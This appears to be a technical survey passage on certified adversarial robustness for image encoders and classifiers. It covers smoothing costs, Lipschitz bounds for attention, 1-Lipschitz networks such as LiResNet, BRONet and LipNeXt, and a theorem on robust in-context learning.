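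On Tiered-ImageNet, basic LeFCert took about 0.1 seconds per test image, LeFCert-L about 1 second, and the version with a diffusion model about 74 seconds. These figures are based on the caption of the paper's timing table, where the times are for ten rounds of five test images. In the main text, the times for LeFCert-L and the diffusion version are for one round, which would make both ten times slower.

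### Who still needs a different encoder?

A customer with the encoder's weights, labelled images and enough computing power can get most of the benefit without new pre-training. On ImageNet, an adapter alone matched DMAE up to a radius of 1.5. Changing the pre-training would be worth considering for larger radii, or if the provider can spread the cost over many customers. Mixed-noise pre-training also lets customers adapt the encoder on clean images alone.

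A customer who can train only a head has more to gain, as the jump from 16.5% to 72.6% on CIFAR-10 suggests. The denoiser in Feature-Space Smoothing offers an alternative. It comes before the encoder and has only about 10 million weights, so the customer could run it locally and send the cleaned copies to the server. Xia and colleagues trained their denoiser with gradients from the encoder, which a remote customer wouldn't have, but one trained only to reconstruct images might still help.

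None of these methods solves the problem of a customer who can make only a few queries. In these experiments, smoothing took 10,000 to 100,000 encoder passes to certify each test image, and using fewer noisy copies lowers the largest radius it can certify. With σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% chance of error, 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.38, even if every copy gets the same label. REaaS needs two queries per test image, but it can return a useful radius only if the provider can prove a tight bound on the encoder's sensitivity. Training on attacks or noise has not yet been shown to make such a proof possible.

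## Can the sensitivity of large encoders be kept small and provable?

The sensitivity of some large networks can be kept provably small. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, January 2026) reported image classifiers with up to two billion parameters that provably never magnify a perturbation. But these are supervised classifiers, and no one appears to have published a test of such a network as an encoder for new tasks. Most large encoders are transformers, and the known bounds on a transformer's sensitivity are still too loose to be useful.

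As in smaller networks, the product of the layers' norms becomes a looser bound on sensitivity as depth increases, and CROWN's running time rises steeply with width. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, argue that as an ordinarily trained network grows, certifying it takes too much computation or becomes too imprecise. Training therefore has to produce a network that is easy to certify. In transformers, the attention layers are a further obstacle.

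### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. An attention layer replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between tokens. The input therefore determines both the values being averaged and their weights.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any ℓp norm. A case with three tokens, each a single number, shows why. Let the tokens be s, t and −t. The new value of the first token is

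[s·exp(s²) + t·exp(st) − t·exp(−st)] / [exp(s²) + exp(st) + exp(−st)].

At s = 0, all three weights are equal and the output is 0. For a tiny s, exp(st) is about 1 + st, so the numerator is about s + 2st² and the denominator is about 3. The layer therefore multiplies a small change in the first token by about (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no finite constant bounds this factor for every input. With t = 100, raising the first token from 0 to 0.1 gives the second token almost all the weight, and the output rises from 0 to nearly 100.

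Pixel values have limits, so a transformer's sensitivity on real images may still be finite. Luo and colleagues list several bounds for inputs of limited size. For 197 tokens (a common number for vision transformers) with a combined length of at most 1, and weight matrices of norm 1, one formula bounds the layer's stretch by about 78,000 and a tighter one by at most 54. But even if the features stayed that short throughout the network, multiplying a bound of 54 over twelve layers would give more than 10²⁰. Layer normalisation, another standard part of transformers, adds to the problem because it magnifies changes more as a token's values become more alike.

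Researchers have designed attention layers that do have a Lipschitz constant, for example by computing the weights from distances between tokens instead of dot products. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried some of these designs, but none came close to the certified accuracy of their convolutional networks. They suspect the bounds on these layers are too loose. According to Brau and colleagues, no one has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

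A tight Lipschitz bound can sharply reduce a language model's accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy was 21% with a bound below 10, and matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required a bound of 10²⁶⁴. The true Lipschitz constant may be far lower, but a certificate that divides by 10²⁶⁴ allows essentially no perturbation.

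Lai, Xue and colleagues averaged CLIP's features over noisy copies of the image. This avoids the problem, but each image then takes many passes through the transformer.

### Layers that cannot stretch distances

A layer is 1-Lipschitz if it never increases the distance between two inputs. A chain of such layers, of any depth, is also 1-Lipschitz. The simplest way to get this property is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm, but the matrix may then shrink most directions while leaving one unchanged. After many such layers, little of the input's variation would remain.

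Orthogonal matrices avoid this. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length, so every singular value is 1. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, which makes the product bound exact for the linear layers at any depth.

The activations matter too. ReLU turns the pair (−3, 1) into (0, 1), so the pair loses most of its length. Many 1-Lipschitz networks instead use MinMax, which sorts each pair of values. It turns (−3, 1) into (1, −3), which has the same length.

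Once a network's Lipschitz constant L is known, one forward pass is enough to certify a prediction, because the certified radius is the top class's lead over the runner-up divided by √2·L. With L = 1, a lead of 0.4 gives a radius of 0.28. Hu, Zou and colleagues used this method to certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in under a minute, which is far faster than smoothing.

A 1-Lipschitz encoder would also simplify Qu and colleagues' client-server arrangement. The client's feature-space radius would already hold for the input image, so the server wouldn't need to run CROWN or provide a second interface.

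However, a small Lipschitz constant does little good if the leads are small too. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a 1-Lipschitz network trained mainly for accuracy was too brittle to be certified at useful perturbation sizes. The training used a high "temperature", which here means multiplying the scores by a large number before computing the cross-entropy. If that number is 100, a lead of 0.05 becomes 5 and the loss is already close to zero, so further training does little to widen the lead.

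### LiResNet: a penalty with a tighter bound

Hu, Zou and colleagues kept the penalty approach but changed the network to make its bound tighter. For an ordinary residual block x + g(x), the usual bound is 1 plus the bound on g. This is exact only if g's output points in the same direction as x, which is unlikely in a space with many dimensions. If g has a norm of 0.5 and its output is always perpendicular to x, the block's true stretch is √1.25 ≈ 1.12, but the bound is 1.5. Over ten such blocks, the true stretch would be about 3 and the bound about 58.

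LiResNet puts a single convolution in each residual branch and moves the activation outside the block. Since x + Conv(x) is linear, it equals one convolution with a slightly different kernel, and power iteration can estimate its norm directly. The skip connection still makes deep networks easier to train.

They trained three kinds of network with the same loss on CIFAR-10. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14:

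| Blocks | Plain convolutional network | Ordinary ResNet | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| 18 | Training failed | 60.1% | 66.6% |

Only LiResNet benefited from extra depth, though the gain from tripling it was just 1.1 percentage points.

The loss builds on GloRo, which puts the Lipschitz bound inside the classification loss. For an image of class y, it raises the score of a competing class i by the most that class could gain on y under attack:

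ε · ‖w_y − w_i‖ · K,

where ε is the target radius, w_y and w_i are rows of the final layer, and K bounds the stretch of all the earlier layers. Training then has to classify the image correctly despite this handicap.

The original loss focuses on the correct class's strongest competitor. With many classes, that competitor keeps changing, and progress against one class can undo progress against another. Hu, Zou and colleagues therefore raise the scores of all the incorrect classes at once, but stop raising a score when it ties with that of the correct class. This increased LiResNet's certified accuracy from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, which has ten.

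This loss also fixes a flaw in the penalty of Qu and colleagues, which an encoder can lower just by shrinking its features. If the features shrink tenfold and the final layer's weights grow tenfold, K falls tenfold but ‖w_y − w_i‖ rises tenfold, so the handicap stays the same. However, the loss needs labels and a head during pre-training.

### BRONet: orthogonal by construction

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, replaced the penalised layers in LiResNet's backbone with orthogonal ones. Their method, BRO, trains an unrestricted matrix V and computes the layer's weights as

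W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The matrix W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, if V is the single column (1, 0), W turns (3, 4) into (−3, 4). Reflections preserve length, so W stays orthogonal throughout training as long as V's columns are linearly independent. For convolutions, BRO applies the formula to the small matrix at each spatial frequency.

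Unlike BRO, some earlier methods reach orthogonality only through a series of approximations. Lai, Huang and colleagues found that one of these methods, LOT, produced a non-orthogonal layer when they started it from a common random initialisation.

A network with a small Lipschitz constant can fit only a limited range of functions, so it can't give every image a large lead. They therefore also changed the loss to a "logit annealing" loss, which reduces the weight of images that already have a comfortable lead and leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

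On ImageNet, BRONet reached 49.3% clean accuracy and 37.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. Its orthogonal layers, called BRO layers, account for only a small part of the improvement over LiResNet. The BRONet paper's own LiResNet baseline had 35.3% certified accuracy. The new loss raised this to 36.6%, a different pooling layer raised it to 37.1%, and the BRO layers added the last 0.5 points.

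### Penalty or constraint?

Lai, Huang and colleagues also compared backbone layers on CIFAR-10 with the same loss and four million extra generated images. They left the rest of the LiResNet design unchanged, so even the networks with orthogonal backbones kept some penalised layers.

| Backbone | Backbone layers | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
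| Penalised | 12 | 83 million | 86.7% | 78.1% | 54.2% |
| BRO | 12 | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| Cayley (orthogonal) | 6 | 68 million | 86.7% | 77.7% | 54.3% |
| LOT (orthogonal) | 2 | 59 million | 85.7% | 76.4% | 52.2% |

The penalty did about as well as the best constraint. Cayley and LOT used so much memory that their networks had to be shallower, which may explain their lower scores.

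An orthogonal layer has a tighter bound in principle, but training can bring other layers close to it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that several kinds of layer that only limit the norm become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. This makes sense with a loss that rewards large leads, because shrinking any direction makes a large lead harder to achieve. A plain spectral-norm penalty, such as the one Qu and colleagues use, has no such reward and only pushes down the largest singular values.

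Training with the penalty is also faster. On a machine with eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 5.3 minutes for LiResNet and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

A penalty rarely reaches its target exactly, and the effect of missing it depends on how the provider computes the certificate. If training aims for a norm of 1 in each of twelve layers but ends with 1.1, the product of the norms is about 3.1. If the provider divides by this product, a lead of 0.4 gives a radius of 0.09 instead of 0.28, which is smaller but still valid. If the provider assumes that the target was met and divides by 1, the certificate overstates the guaranteed radius about threefold.

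Even a provider that measures the norms can underestimate them, because power iteration approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues describe Gram iteration, which approaches it from above, so stopping early can't produce a false certificate. They also report that a formal check of GloRo's reference code found exploitable flaws. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that radius.

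Constraints also depend on exact arithmetic. If rounding errors raised the norm of each of 32 blocks from 1 to 1.01, the network's bound would be 1.37, and a stated radius of 1 should be 0.73. A provider can guard against this by measuring the norms of the finished weights in high precision.

### LipNeXt and the results on ImageNet

LipNeXt makes orthogonal layers practical at a much larger scale. It trains the orthogonal matrix directly instead of computing it from an unrestricted one at every step. An ordinary gradient step would break orthogonality, so the optimiser multiplies the matrix by a small rotation exp(A), where Aᵀ = −A. The result stays orthogonal because the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

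Computing exp(A) exactly is slow, but for small steps I + A + A²/2 is very close to it. For a rotation of 0.03 radians in a plane, this approximation stretches vectors by about one part in ten million. To stop such errors from building up, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson reset each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

LipNeXt also removes convolutions. A convolution that acts on one channel at a time can preserve all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift of the image, possibly with the sign reversed. For example, a kernel with two neighbouring entries p and q turns a single pixel of value 1 into (p, q), so p² + q² must equal 1. It turns two neighbouring pixels of value 1 into (p, p + q, q), whose squared length is 2 + 2pq. This must equal the input's squared length, 2, so p or q must be zero. LipNeXt therefore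 mixes information between positions by shifting some of the features one step up, down, left or right, with learned orthogonal matrices applied before and after.

The table compares the ImageNet results. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained a separate network for each radius, because a larger target radius reduces clean accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Trained for 36/255: clean | Trained for 36/255: certified | Trained for 1: clean | Trained for 1: certified |
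|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 86 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | No result | No result |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | No result | No result |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

(The LiResNet results at a radius of 1 come from *LipNeXt*, which gives the network's size as 51 million parameters. Hu, Zou and colleagues give 86 million.)

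At the smaller radius, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt beats BRONet trained with generated images by only 0.5 percentage points, despite having 23 times as many parameters. LipNeXt used no generated images on ImageNet, so adding them might widen its lead. The radius, 36/255, is tiny. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of that size changes each colour value by less than a tenth of a brightness level.

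The gains at a radius of 1 are clearer, but smoothing is still far ahead. Cohen and colleagues' smoothed ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, certifies 37% of ImageNet photographs at this radius, and DMAE certifies 64.6%. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points. At that rate, reaching 37% would take about eleven more doublings, or more than four trillion parameters, so increasing size alone probably won't be enough to match smoothing.

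Still, widening the network kept helping at the sizes tested. On 400 ImageNet classes, with 32 layers and a radius of 1, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling the width again raised accuracy to 30.0%. Each doubling roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Adding layers helped up to 64, but 128 layers did no better.

One training pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for the one-billion-parameter LipNeXt, less than for the much smaller BRONet. LipNeXt can use low-precision arithmetic, whereas LiResNet's penalty sometimes caused numerical overflow at low precision. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which current software handles less efficiently.

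### From classifier to reusable encoder

Without its final layer, a LipNeXt classifier is an encoder with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A customer could freeze it, train a linear head for a new task and use the head's normalised margin as the certified radius.

The certificate would be valid for any task, but the ImageNet results don't show how large it would be on other tasks. Training rewarded features that separate ImageNet's classes by a wide distance, and a new task may depend on details that those features barely capture. Choosing a radius is also harder for a provider than for someone training a classifier. An encoder trained for a radius of 1 might suit customers who need large certificates, but its clean accuracy is 41% on its own training classes, so it would probably serve other customers badly.

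Pre-training a 1-Lipschitz encoder without labels would need a loss that rewards distance between the features of different images, as well as differences in direction. MoCo's original loss depends only on direction, so the encoder could reach a low loss with feature vectors only 0.01 long. Any two images would then be at most 0.02 apart in feature space, and no head that gave different images different labels could certify a radius above 0.02. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson leave training on large sets of captioned images, like those used for CLIP, to future work.

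The closest work on pre-trained encoders certifies the classifier without changing the encoder. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) fits a mixture of Gaussian distributions to an encoder's features and builds a classifier from it. If the true feature distribution is a distance ε from the fitted mixture, certified accuracy falls by at most √(ε/2), so a distance of 0.02 could lower it by up to 10 percentage points. The theorem assumes the encoder's Lipschitz constant near each input is known, but in practice the method estimates it. An underestimate would make the certified radius too large.

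### A theorem about robustness on new tasks

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) proves that robustness can carry over to new tasks without limiting every layer's sensitivity. It studies in-context learning, in which a transformer learns a task from labelled examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The attacker perturbs only the new input the model has to classify and leaves the examples clean.

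Each task has two classes, labelled +1 and −1. An input of class y is y·U·a, where the vector a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. The matrix U is a random rotation or reflection chosen separately for each task, while μ and Σ are the same for all tasks. The data in a new task therefore has the same structure as the training data but a different orientation.

The transformers use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax that turns dot products into weights. New inputs also can't influence how the model processes the examples. For a given set of examples, the output is therefore a linear function of the new input, so the input's exact distance to the decision boundary is easy to compute. This avoids the problem that attention has no Lipschitz constant, but only because the attacker can't change the examples.

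Kumano proves that adversarial pre-training on T tasks with N examples each brings the error under attack close to the lowest any classifier could achieve. With high probability, the gap is at most a constant times (1/√T + 1/N). Standard pre-training generally leaves a fixed gap, even with unlimited tasks and examples.

For example, suppose μ = (1, 0.2), and the two coordinates vary independently with variances 1 and 0.01. The second coordinate differs little between the classes but is very reliable. The best classifier for clean data divides each coordinate's mean by its variance, which gives weights of (1, 20). An attacker can easily exploit the large second weight. The most robust classifier adds a number τ to each variance before dividing, and τ grows with the size of the perturbation. For perturbations of size 0.54, τ is 1 and the weights are about (0.5, 0.2).

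| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best for clean data | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Best under attack | 86.0% | 69.2% |

Clean accuracy must fall here because a robust classifier has to rely less on its most informative coordinate. Kumano proves that this trade-off can persist with unlimited data. Robust learning can also need more examples. A model may need only one example to get within a fixed distance of the best possible error on clean inputs, but a number proportional to √d to get equally close on attacked inputs, where d is the number of input dimensions.

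The theorem also assumes that the perturbation is smaller than the length of μ, since otherwise the attacker could erase the difference between the classes. The transformer needs at least as many layers as Σ has distinct variances in directions where μ is non-zero. Training must also reach the lowest possible loss, which it may not do in practice. Kumano proves that gradual training reaches an optimal solution, but only for a two-layer model with at most two such variances and a single trained matrix.

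Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary softmax attention on pairs of image classes that did not appear in pre-training:

| Dataset | Pre-training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | Standard | 77.4% | 27.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Adversarial | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Standard | 78.0% | 23.8% |
| Caltech-256 | Adversarial | 74.6% | 62.4% |

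Adversarial pre-training helped considerably on both datasets, though it reduced clean accuracy more on Tiny-ImageNet. But the theorem doesn't cover softmax attention or real photographs, so it doesn't certify these empirical results. Kumano notes that the value of the approach at the scale of modern pre-training is still unknown.
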